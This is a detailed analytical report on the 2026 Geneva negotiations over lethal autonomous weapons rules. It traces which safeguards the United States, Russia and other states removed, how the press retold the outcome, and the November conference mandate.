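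The change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States was already resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. Both governments also want to keep the talks in Geneva, under a UN-hosted convention that lets them block decisions they dislike. In the General Assembly, the majority can outvote them. Russia called talks in other forums counterproductive.

The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, combined several of these ideas in an analysis published on 27 September. According to 谭's summary, the institute attributed the cuts to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russia's distrust of multilateral norms led by the West. It added that both countries have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which puts them in a similar position in arms control.

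The votes fit what the institute wrote about Washington, and the complaint about "rules of engagement" fits what it wrote about Moscow. The point about shared status is weaker. France and the United Kingdom also have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but France was ready to accept Thursday's draft, and the British delegate called it clearer and more concise than earlier versions.

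### Freedom to act or legal caution

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who campaigns for a treaty, suggested a simpler motive to the Washington Post. According to NV, she described an American team of State Department diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers who were "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". The team's make-up is weak evidence of its motive, because any large military power would send defence officials and lawyers to talks about weapons.

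The requests themselves are better evidence, but they often fit either motive. A lawyer who fears misstating the law and a general who wants no new limits may both ask to remove the same "must". Requests that fit only one of the motives are more useful.

The American delegate was willing to keep the whole measure on incidents if its verb was softened, which fits legal caution. Russia refused even "need to" and insisted on "are encouraged to", which fits a wish to decide for itself. On bias, the Americans suggested dropping the qualifier "as feasible", which made the recommendation slightly firmer. This suggests that they cared about more than freedom of action.

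Paragraph 39(c), on predictable and reliable weapons, is evidence for the other motive. It was introduced by "should", so it was a recommendation and did not claim to state a legal duty. Yet the American delegate said he would prefer to delete it. Legal caution explains why he wanted to tie paragraph 39 to humanitarian law, but not why he wanted to remove this part. He may have thought the terms were too vague to fix in the time left. He may also have wanted to avoid a standard that others could later apply to American weapons.

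Membership in Additional Protocol I is also a poor guide to which states supported the draft. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are outside the protocol and objected to parts of the text, but so did Russia and China, which are parties. Pakistan, which signed the protocol but never ratified it, was among the draft's strongest defenders.

Legal caution therefore probably explains most of the American changes to the verbs, while a wish to keep freedom of action better explains the deletions the US sought. Russia's wish to make these decisions itself explains nearly all of its requests.

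### Did they coordinate?

There is no public evidence that the two governments planned the cuts together, although the title of the East Asia Institute's publication describes them as cooperating to obstruct regulation. Several exchanges as late as Thursday afternoon suggest that they had not.

The clearest disagreement was over whether humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". When the Russian delegate said the American objection was new to him, the American delegate answered that his government had raised it at earlier sessions. Russia then suggested that the two delegations talk informally to find a compromise. That offer to settle a disagreement is the only direct contact between them that came up in the public meeting.

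They also differed over responsibility. Russia wanted the text to use both "responsible" and "accountable" throughout. The American delegate asked for time because some delegations treated the words as synonyms, while others took accountability to mean holding people to account after a violation. On Tuesday, the recorded objections to the two clauses closest to a check on AI-selected targets had come from the United States, Israel and China.

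Under a consensus rule, Washington and Moscow did not need a common plan. Suppose a draft has five clauses, and one government rejects the first three while another rejects the last three. The third is the only clause both reject, but a text that both can accept contains none of the five, so the result looks like joint work even if the two governments never spoke.

American and Russian diplomats could still have coordinated on Friday, when they spent many hours in the same closed talks. They could have supported each other's requests or traded one for another. Le Poidevin reported that Washington had approached governments for support, but those governments remain unnamed.

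After the group adopted its report, the United States singled out the characterisation of the weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgment as major advances. Russia welcomed the agreement on a report but praised no particular paragraph, and said its position on regulation "remains unchanged". The Americans had more reason to be pleased with the wording on the human role because they had supplied some of it.

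### Israel, India, Turkey and China

Four other governments also pushed to narrow or soften the text, each with its own concerns.

| Government | Party to Additional Protocol I | A main argument | A change it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The text must state the law accurately | "Need to" instead of "must" on incidents |
| Russia | Yes | Existing law suffices, and states should choose how to apply it | Delete the paragraph on design |
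| Israel | No | Some terms set unclear standards | Delete 39(c) |
| India | No | Rules should not hold back legitimate technology | "Are encouraged to" on national measures |
| Turkey | No | No wording from treaties it has not joined | Limit paragraph 45 to a state's own territory |
| China | Yes | Each country has its own jurisdiction and military circumstances | Delete "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable" |

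Israel took the position closest to that of the United States. It voted with Washington in November and December 2025 and supported the American request to delete 39(c). It also wanted to restore the word "appropriate" in paragraph 45, so that states would have to take "appropriate measures necessary" to prevent violations. This would have left more to each state's judgment, since "necessary" alone ties the measures to the result. In den Bosch hesitated to combine the two adjectives. Israel also has an interest in protecting its recent practice, since its forces have used AI extensively in Gaza, according to the Post, as cited by NV.

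India's position is harder to classify. It backed the softer verbs Russia proposed, but on Thursday it said paragraphs 34 to 36, on lawful use and the human role, were "in a good shape". After the adoption it called the elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation. It reminded the preparatory committee that governments live in "different security realities", which for India include two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. India was not simply seeking a shorter text, since it also wanted to add a safeguard against theft and diversion of the weapons.

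Turkey's concerns were the most legalistic. Besides objecting to treaty language, it wanted states to answer for violations on their territory rather than under their jurisdiction, which its delegate called a broader and more contested concept. The delegate did not mention it, but Turkey has a particular reason to be wary of the word "jurisdiction" because the European Court of Human Rights has held that northern Cyprus, where Turkey keeps troops, falls within Turkish jurisdiction. A duty limited to territory would not apply to Turkish forces abroad.

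China agreed with the Americans on several cuts but not on the need for new rules. It told the preparatory committee that it supports continuing to develop rules within the convention. On Thursday its delegate said China had already made concessions and still had unanswered concerns. The binding agreement China favours would cover only narrowly defined weapons, so it can want a treaty and still try to remove clauses that would affect the weapons it intends to keep.

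Other states shared Washington and Moscow's objections to many of the disputed clauses. If the United States and Russia had accepted Thursday's draft as it stood, Turkey and Israel would probably still have asked for changes. It is less likely that either would have opposed both powers by blocking the whole text.

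## How campaigners, governments and the press judged the outcome

Most supporters of a treaty called the adopted text too weak but good enough to start negotiating from. Governments that wanted fewer new rules called it a success. Three weeks later, newspapers were describing the agreement as the work of the United States and Russia, which they said had stripped out safeguards.

### What Human Rights Watch asked for and what it got

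On 1 September Bonnie Docherty urged the expert group to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. She warned that "anything less would undo the progress" of 12 years of talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The adopted text fails that test. Delegations kept measures against bias and on accountability, both of which Docherty had asked them to preserve. But they dropped the reference to ethics, the assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and all four terms beginning with "predictable". They also narrowed the wording on international law. She had wanted the word "human" linked to both "judgment" and "control", but the agreed phrase links it only to "judgment". No public account of the final text clearly states whether delegations kept or cut two other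 measures on her list: the limits on time, area and type of target, and the ability to switch a weapon off.

In a 7 September dispatch, Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It also listed three gains: a characterisation of the weapons, an affirmation that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It concluded that the text was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

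The two verdicts are compatible because they are about different questions. Docherty was speaking to delegates who were still bargaining, and if a campaigner had told them a weaker text was acceptable, they would probably have produced one. The dispatch dealt with whether governments could begin negotiating from what they had. To start, they need an agreed subject and a rough structure, and they can add the rest later.

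"Sufficient" is a low bar, however. In September 2025, 42 governments called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, when it still covered ethics, design and changes to a weapon's mission. A year later, supporters used much the same words for a text that covered none of these, so the wording reflects their readiness to begin negotiating more than the quality of the text.

The losses could still matter in a negotiation. Under a consensus rule, each side can block the other whether or not the ethics clause is in the draft, but starting from the weaker text puts the burden of argument on those who want more. The clause's supporters now have to persuade every opponent to accept it, whereas if it had stayed, a government that disliked it would have had to explain why it was withdrawing its agreement.

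### Comparing the lists of losses

The dispatch is accurate about most of what it lists, but it overstates how far the law's reach narrowed. It rightly does not say that everything was cut on the last night, since "explainable" and the wider wording on the law had gone by Thursday morning.

The claim that the lost provisions were "widely supported" also holds up, at least for the terms on predictability, which fourteen or more governments had publicly defended. But the list of lost provisions is incomplete. The table compares it with what governments and the ICRC regretted or described as missing at that week's preparatory meeting, and with the Washington Post's account as other outlets relayed it.

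| What the text lost | Dispatch of 7 September | Preparatory meeting | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Yes | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway; Mexico on predictability | Yes |
| Traceability | Yes | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, Norway | No |
| Explainability | Yes | Cuba, Norway | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Cuba, Ireland, Panama | Yes |
| Design and development | Yes | No one | No |
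| Wider international law | Yes | No one | No |
| Human authorisation of changes to targets or mission | No | France, Norway | Perhaps, as the check on AI-identified targets |
| Legal review after modification | No | France, Ireland | No |
| Prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects | No | Brazil, ICRC | No |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | No | No one | No |

Two of the more consequential cuts, the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the review of modified weapons, appear in neither the dispatch nor the press accounts. The manufacturing paragraph had disappeared from all the accounts within days. In den Bosch had removed it himself before the last day, so it did not fit a story about late changes.

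### Verity Coyle's warning

Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms in Human Rights Watch's crisis and conflict division, was blunter. According to NV, she told the Post that it could mean machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. She predicted "more civilian harm, less accountability and a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare".

Reports differ on what she meant by "it". NV put the quotation directly after its account of the removal of the check on AI-identified targets, so its readers would connect the two. 谭 presented the same warning as an expert view of what may happen if rules on lethal AI weapons are too weak.

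Tan's version is easier to defend. Deleting a clause from a non-binding text did not change what armies may lawfully do, but it could still lead indirectly to the harm Coyle described. Treaty negotiators might settle for the weaker wording, or a defence ministry might skip a test it would have paid for if its government had promised to carry it out.

Her warning is consistent with the dispatch, which welcomed the affirmation of human control, because governments can affirm a principle and leave out the measures that would make anyone follow it. The ICRC made a similar criticism.

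### A missed opportunity

The ICRC told the preparatory committee that the report affirmed two points the ICRC had emphasised for years, that people must retain control and judgment in the use of force and that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Its account, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript, leaves little doubt that the statement on accountability remained in the report after the last night.

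The ICRC said the report lacked "specific operational guidance" for the people who develop and use these weapons. The report mostly recalled general rules instead. The ICRC called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

From the requirement that a weapon be subject to "control and human judgment", an engineer cannot tell whether it may circle over a town for 20 minutes or 20 hours, and an officer cannot tell whether a commander's approval from the morning still counts after the software has added a new type of target. Guidance would settle such questions, or at least specify who has to settle them and when.

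Governments disagreed about how far the text set out practical measures for judgment and control. Italy said the text had measures that "concretely translate" these ideas. Brazil saw "a baseline of measures", while Norway said the text listed only some of the relevant ones. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice, a view close to the ICRC's.

The clauses that delegations cut support the ICRC's reading. Some of them assigned specific duties, requiring a human to authorise a change of targets and states to ensure that significant modifications were reviewed. Without them, the remaining list is probably less useful to an engineer or an officer, though it is not empty.

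On the day of the agreement, Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. The ICRC did not criticise any government by name in its statement to the committee.

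Van Rooijen later told the Post that Washington and Moscow "have the power to block any significant progress" that the majority makes. They can do so within the convention, as can any other party, but not outside it.

### A success that half the speakers regretted in part

About 25 governments spoke in the committee's discussion of the report the following week. Roughly half said it fell short of what they had wanted or lacked important elements. None rejected the report or publicly blamed the United States or Russia for its shortcomings.

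In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said they did not reflect any single delegation's preferred outcome. He knew each delegation had felt it was making difficult concessions, but told them "this is not a loss". Singapore repeated the word "monumental", and the American delegate called the agreement "a collective success of which we all should be proud".

Germany had "deeply" regretted the loss of the manufacturing paragraph on 3 September, but its delegate was more cheerful "after a few nights' rest". Germany would have liked additional elements but saw the text as "an excellent result", given how far apart governments had been and how many ways the talks could have failed. Germany was comparing the text with no text at all, while Human Rights Watch was comparing it with earlier drafts. Both comparisons are fair, and they explain much of the difference between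 the verdicts "excellent" and "watered down".

Austria's delegate was the most direct, saying that the level of ambition was well below Austria's expectations, that important paragraphs had been removed, and that "a few delegations" had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute". He still considered the common understanding no minor feat.

More than two weeks before the Post's article, a government that had taken part in the talks said on the record that a few delegations had made late and far-reaching changes. This statement supports the Post's central claim without relying on an unnamed source, although an Austrian diplomat could also have been one of the people the Post spoke to. It does not establish which delegations made the changes.

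Ireland said that strong elements of the June text "were, unfortunately, lost during our final deliberations". Brazil complained that delegations had diluted the clear language on prohibitions. Mexico wanted more on traceability and accountability, a clearer definition of human judgment and control, and better guarantees of predictability. It added that these differences did not reduce the value of the work.

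Norway explained the losses more gently than Austria did. It said a number of important measures "did not reach sufficient maturity in time", and gave human authorisation of changes to a weapon's mission as an example. The United States also cited a lack of time, but for different topics, including the review of modified weapons.

Lack of time better explains the outcome on modified weapons than the outcome on changes to a weapon's mission. The United States had suggested its own wording on modified weapons, so another week might have produced a compromise. But it had been objecting to the clause on mission changes all summer, and more time had not brought agreement.

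The praise is harder to interpret than the complaints. Diplomats usually congratulate a chair who has just finished, and governments with opposite aims all had reason to present the report as a success. Russia, Israel and the United States cited it as a reason to keep working within the convention, while Ireland, Norway and Brazil cited it as a reason to start negotiating. Calling the text a failure would have weakened either argument.

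Colombia wanted future work to build on the explanation of the characterisation that in den Bosch had read out on Friday, although that explanation is not part of the text. Ireland also described it as accompanying the agreed elements. Their support makes it somewhat harder for a government to dismiss the explanation later as one ambassador's opinion.

### From doubt to agreement to blame

The press published three different accounts in just over three weeks. Delegations reached consensus on the night of 4 September. That same day, Le Poidevin reported that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. OECD's *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry of the same date in a database of AI incidents, recorded stalled talks and a lack of consensus.

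Press coverage the next day was mostly favourable. Agence France-Presse reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Express Tribune ran the report with a post by the Dutch foreign minister that began "Positive news from Geneva". The Netherlands had chaired the talks, and the minister wrote that his country had helped shape the result.

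The figure of 128 countries is the convention's entire membership. Consensus means only that no party objected, so the figure does not show that 128 governments studied the text and approved it. The text also does much more than define the weapons. The agency reported that UN member states would decide in November whether to move towards a treaty, but only the convention's parties could take that decision.

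After the Post published its account on 26 September, headlines began to name the United States and Russia. The accusation had been made before. Agence France-Presse had included van Rooijen's criticism near the end of its report, and Human Rights Watch had named both governments on 7 September. The Post added how they had done it, describing the 15 hours, the lawyers, the closed room and the deleted check on AI-identified targets. Most outlets that retold the story led with some version of the deletion or with the general charge that the two powers had weakened the rules.

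### How the story travelled

Ukrainian outlets quickly reported on the Post's article. NV put the removal of "ethical safeguards" in its headline and gave one of the fullest summaries. In the magazine *Focus*, Кадук (2026) opened *Смертоносна зброя* ("Lethal weapons") with American and Russian opposition to human control over AI's decisions to strike, and referred readers to an article by the scientist Dmytro Chumachenko on how widely Russia uses AI in the war.

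In *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency УНН led with the possibility that machines might get more freedom to decide whom to attack, which could increase the risk of mistaken strikes and civilian deaths. Its readers live under drone attack, so who picks the targets is a practical question for them. But NV and Кадук did not mention that Ukraine's delegation had supported the draft of 3 September.

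The harshest headline was on a report by the news agency UNIAN, republished by InternetUA as *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) ("Russia and the US jointly sabotage the convention on military AI"). The report also includes a comparison by one of the Post's sources, omitted from some retellings, of the session to death by a thousand paper cuts. The comparison fits Thursday's public debate, where many disputes were over a verb or a short phrase.

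In Germany, n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) reported that the two countries were "watering down" regulation, and asked above the headline whether there would be no human control. Its summary said the talks had been making tangible progress until Moscow and Washington joined forces on the last day. This overstates how sudden the change was, because both governments had publicly objected to many paragraphs the day before. The story was of national interest in Germany because the German government had been ready to accept Thursday's draft.

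The Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, did not dispute the Post's story. Its article *РФ и США исключили ряд пунктов из проекта контроля за военным ИИ* (2026) opened by reporting, citing the Post, that Russia and the United States had removed "fundamental" restrictions on military AI. The article left out the campaigners' warnings and added a statement by Guterres that the countries most capable in AI bear the main responsibility for it and must cooperate even when they are rivals. It presented Russia as the equal of the United States throughout, which would interest a Russian audience.

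谭's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua was a sober summary that began with the deleted safeguards and ended with the Pentagon's unfinished revision of its directive. That ending drew attention to the difference between what Washington required at home and what it opposed in Geneva. When the Chinese-language site Phoenix published 谭's text, it moved the struggles of smaller delegations into the headline. It also added an unattributed view that the two powers wanted to write the world's rules on AI weapons themselves rather than leave them to the UN. Both points concern how two great powers treat other countries, which a Chinese audience had reason to notice.

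IANS gave its Indian readers more context for judging the story than most outlets did. It included Human Rights Watch's list of what the text had lost, explained that consensus lets individual countries block stronger provisions, and reported that the text still required human control and judgment.

### A check on targets becomes "human control"

Outlets changed the clause on AI-identified targets as they retold it. The Post's version was already stricter than any clause in the public drafts, and some headlines went further. Two of those headlines ran on Israeli news sites: *ברית מפתיעה* ("Surprising alliance") on ynet (קאהאן, 2026), and *США и Россия добились исключения из правил ООН требования о человеческом контроле* ("The US and Russia secured the removal of a human control requirement from UN rules") on the Russian-language NEWSru.co.il (2026).

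| Outlet | What the two governments removed or opposed, in its version |
|---|---|
| IANS | A requirement for people to review targets selected by AI |
| 谭 | Human review, before a strike, of military targets identified by AI |
| УНН | A mandatory human check of the target before a strike |
| Российская газета | A human re-check of targets that the AI "intends" to strike |
| קאהאן | Human approval before an attack |
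| Кадук, headline | Human control over AI's decisions to strike |
| NEWSru.co.il, headline | The requirement for human control over military AI |

Reviewing a target is different from approving an attack. An analyst can confirm that a building is a command post and leave the decision to strike it to someone else, or to a machine. The last two versions conflict with the text both governments accepted, which requires "control and human judgment". NEWSru.co.il corrected the impression in the summary below its headline, where it mentioned only a check on targets.

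קאהאן's summary noted that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and that it is becoming harder to separate an algorithm's recommendation from a decision to fire. The subject was familiar in Israel because of the war in Gaza, although the Geneva rules did not cover software that only advises people.

### Treaty, sabotage and alliance

The most common legal mistake was to treat the text as a treaty or a draft treaty. InternetUA reported that the two governments were seeking to remove provisions from "an international treaty", although the expert group had adopted its non-binding text three weeks earlier. Кадук described the talks as preparation for a global treaty, though he later noted that they were not binding. 谭 also reported that the talks aimed at a treaty, but added that they had no legal force for now. The description closest to the expert group's mandate came from n-tv,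 which referred to a "possible" treaty. The mandate left the nature of any instrument open.

Human Rights Watch, like some journalists, mistakenly described the draft rules as a treaty, writing that the final version narrowed "the scope of the treaty". The mistake matters because readers who believe that two governments cut a rule out of a treaty will wrongly conclude that the law on these weapons has changed.

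Words such as "jointly", "common cause" and "alliance" suggest a plan, for which there is no public evidence. "Sabotage" is also hard to reconcile with an agreement that both governments joined and later praised. By contrast, the Greek headline of Newpost's *Αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026), published on 16 November, announced a "disagreement of the US and Russia" at the UN over the control of AI in war. The Greek phrase can mean that the two disagreed with everyone else or with each other, and both had happened in September.

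The retellings most often left out other governments' role. Xinhua mentioned only the United States and Russia, although China had sought several of the same cuts. IANS did not mention India's own objections to the draft. These outlets were summarising an American article about two delegations, so the omission may have come from that article.

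## Agreement by consensus and the November conference

In September, governments that wanted a treaty accepted weaker rules so that the United States and Russia would join the agreement. They could instead have refused and tried to write stronger rules without those two countries. The Review Conference in November was a first test of what the treaty's supporters had gained by compromising.

### Keeping the military powers in

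Singapore argued for patience before the preparatory committee in September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted that many consider a legally binding instrument the gold standard and said Singapore shared that hope. But the delegate said a premature treaty would fall short of that standard, because it would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out.

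This argument assumes that a treaty binds only the states that join it, that a small number of states will build and use most of the weapons, and that those states will not join a treaty they consider premature. If all three are true, a treaty without those states would leave most of the weapons unregulated. South Africa, which wanted negotiations to start, also warned that spreading the talks over several forums could deepen divisions.

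To justify the September cuts, supporters of this view must also assume that the military powers will agree to more later, and the evidence for that is mixed. The United States and Russia consented to the expert group's eleven short principles in 2019 and to its much fuller set of elements in 2026. But the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2024, then opposed one in 2025.

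### Going ahead without them

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. A treaty binds its members, including countries that do not have these weapons yet but may soon buy them.
2. It can also influence states outside it, because they have allies, customers and investors inside it.
3. Under consensus, the states most attached to the weapons decide how far the rules go.
4. Delay costs lives if armed forces are already using the weapons.

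A strong treaty with many members may prevent more harm than a weak text that everyone accepts. Stop Killer Robots argued in August that if some states would not take part, the others had to go ahead without them, and that starting mattered more than the choice of forum.

The second premise is the most disputed, and the main evidence for it comes from landmines and cluster munitions.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

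In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the convention, and they finished the treaty in 1997. Norway started a similar process that led to a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets that often fail to explode. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

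Some non-members still changed their conduct. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, when political opposition had made exports difficult. Singapore is outside both treaties but stopped exporting both weapons. Its main arms company, ST Engineering, announced in 2015 that it no longer made either. Norway's state pension fund had earlier excluded the company from its investments over landmines. Campaigners' annual count of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

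The treaties do not fully explain the restraint or the fall in casualties. The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before there was a treaty, so public revulsion may have produced both the treaty and the restraint. Casualties also fell because deminers cleared land and some wars ended.

The restraint has also weakened under military pressure. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

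The two treaties therefore seem to have influenced outsiders most when the weapons were of limited use to them. This suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have less influence on outsiders, because the big armed forces increasingly see these weapons as central. Violations would also be harder to prove than with landmines, which anyone can recognise in a field, because the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person chose its target. The first premise does not depend on this, because a treaty would still bind the many countries that have yet to buy such weapons.

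There is also a precedent for refusing a weak text. At the CCW's Review Conference in 2011, the United States and other owners of cluster munitions backed a protocol that would have restricted some types and allowed others. About 50 states objected, mainly because it would have undercut the stronger 2008 treaty they already had, and the protocol failed. In September 2026, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no comparable treaty, so they had more to lose by refusing a weak text.

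### The options before the conference

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore gave the preparatory committee a working paper on possible next steps within the convention. Delegations' comments in the United Nations transcript show that the options included continuing the expert group's existing mandate and using Article 8, under which a majority can call a negotiating conference. Brazil called continuing the mandate unacceptable, and Panama thought using Article 8 was worth exploring.

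Governments had to settle what the group would do next and what kind of document should come out of it. They favoured four main answers:

- **Renewed discussion.** Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. India wanted time for further deliberation, and for states to compare how they were applying the agreed elements.
- **A negotiating mandate with the form left open.** Norway wanted to aim for a binding instrument but also leave room for practical guidelines. France preferred negotiations but would accept another mandate that had consensus.
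- **A binding protocol.** Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiating one.
- **A political declaration or similar document.** States would make commitments without ratifying anything. Switzerland was open to combining binding and political commitments.

A discussion group can do its job by reporting that governments disagree, but negotiators have to finish a text. The ICRC's representative told the committee that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument the elements were meant for.

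In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, suggested a slower timetable, according to Løvold (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

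The United States replied with a working paper dated 4 November, which the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons", 2026). The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

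| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American argument about speed is stronger than its five-year timetable suggests. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound by it. The protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years from adoption to entry into force. If states had adopted the seven countries' protocol in late 2027 and ratified it at the same pace, it would have taken effect in 2030, slightly later than the first version of the American document. Unlike the American document, however, the protocol would have been binding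 on its members.

### A majority that could not decide

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch.

Support kept growing during the conference. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

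Seventy parties are about 55% of the membership, but under the consensus rule any one of the other 58 could stop a decision. In September the supporters had joined a recommendation that the conference decide "by consensus" on the group's future work.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day, Monday 16 November (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which consulted the final document on the UN's website, they also could not formally review how the convention was working or agree on the opening part of a final declaration. The document does not name the states that objected.

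Delegations negotiated the mandate in private. Løvold gives the fullest account of how the wording changed. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group. He openly favours a treaty, and he bases parts of his account on what delegates told him.

| Time | Proposed task, by Løvold's account |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
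| Thursday evening | The same, with its main parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

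By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the promise of a protocol. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Whether that was true or a bargaining tactic, further concessions by the treaty's supporters could not have produced a negotiating mandate that night.

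The change of verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a treaty. The expert group's 2021 mandate was also to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), but no instrument came of it.

The group's task has changed more. It had to produce "possible measures" in 2021 and "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now it has to produce an instrument. This change is the best evidence that the November decision did more than extend the old talks.

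### The new mandate

The conference officially ended on 20 November, although delegates reached agreement early on the 21st. Under the terms reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the group is to write an instrument, without prejudging its nature, that sets out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

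The first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027 and the second from 30 August to 3 September. At ten days a year, the group has 20 days of formal meetings to write the instrument, compared with the 30 it took to agree on the elements. In September, Panama suggested that a group without a negotiating mandate should meet for no more than five days, because it doubted that repeating the old discussions was worth the cost. The conference estimated that ten days would cost $348,700.

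2028 is the deadline for the group's report, which also needs consensus. The parties would then have to adopt the instrument and, if it were a protocol, ratify it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) could leave readers expecting the rules themselves by that year.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new mandate is a significant step forward from the 2023 one, but it falls well short of Schialer's draft.

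Løvold's conclusion that the United States and Russia got what they had sought is true of the consensus rule, which lets either of them block a protocol in 2028. But the United States had asked for five years and a document that would certainly be non-binding. It got two years, and whether the document will be binding is still undecided. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, but the group now has to draft a document.

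The Americans did better on the content of the mandate. In September their delegate had asked the group to continue by "further elaborating and clarifying how IHL rules apply", and to work out what measures states should take to comply. The new mandate gives the group much the same tasks.

### The endorsed text and the lost safeguards

The conference formally endorsed the elements that the expert group had adopted in September. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports some details that the September statements had left open. The text calls for suitable limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation and on the types of target, and for the ability to deactivate a weapon where feasible. Both were among the measures that Human Rights Watch had asked delegations to preserve.

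The exclusion for specific targets applies only when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine both the target and the timing. If an operator selects a radar but leaves the timing of the strike to the munition, the weapon is probably still covered.

Endorsement restored none of the parts that delegations had cut, but it did not rule out restoring them later. The September recommendation had left the result of future discussions open, and Switzerland said at the time that the missing parts should stay under consideration.

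Review after modification has the best chance of returning, because the United States listed it among the subjects that needed more time. Clauses on predictability and reliability could return as measures that help states apply the law, the link the American delegation had asked for. The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects could return if drafters kept it closer to the existing rule on indiscriminate attacks.

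Other clauses face more resistance. The United States objected throughout the summer to requiring human authorisation for changes to a weapon's targets or mission. A ban on manufacturing or transferring unlawful weapons would probably require the group to agree first that the law needs developing, which Russia denies. Clauses on ethics fit least well into a mandate based on humanitarian law. Because agreement requires consensus, any government that wanted these clauses removed in September can block them in 2028.

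### What the September concessions bought

Those who accepted the cuts wanted an agreed text to bring to the conference, and most of them wanted the conference to start negotiations based on it. The conference endorsed the text, but negotiations did not follow.

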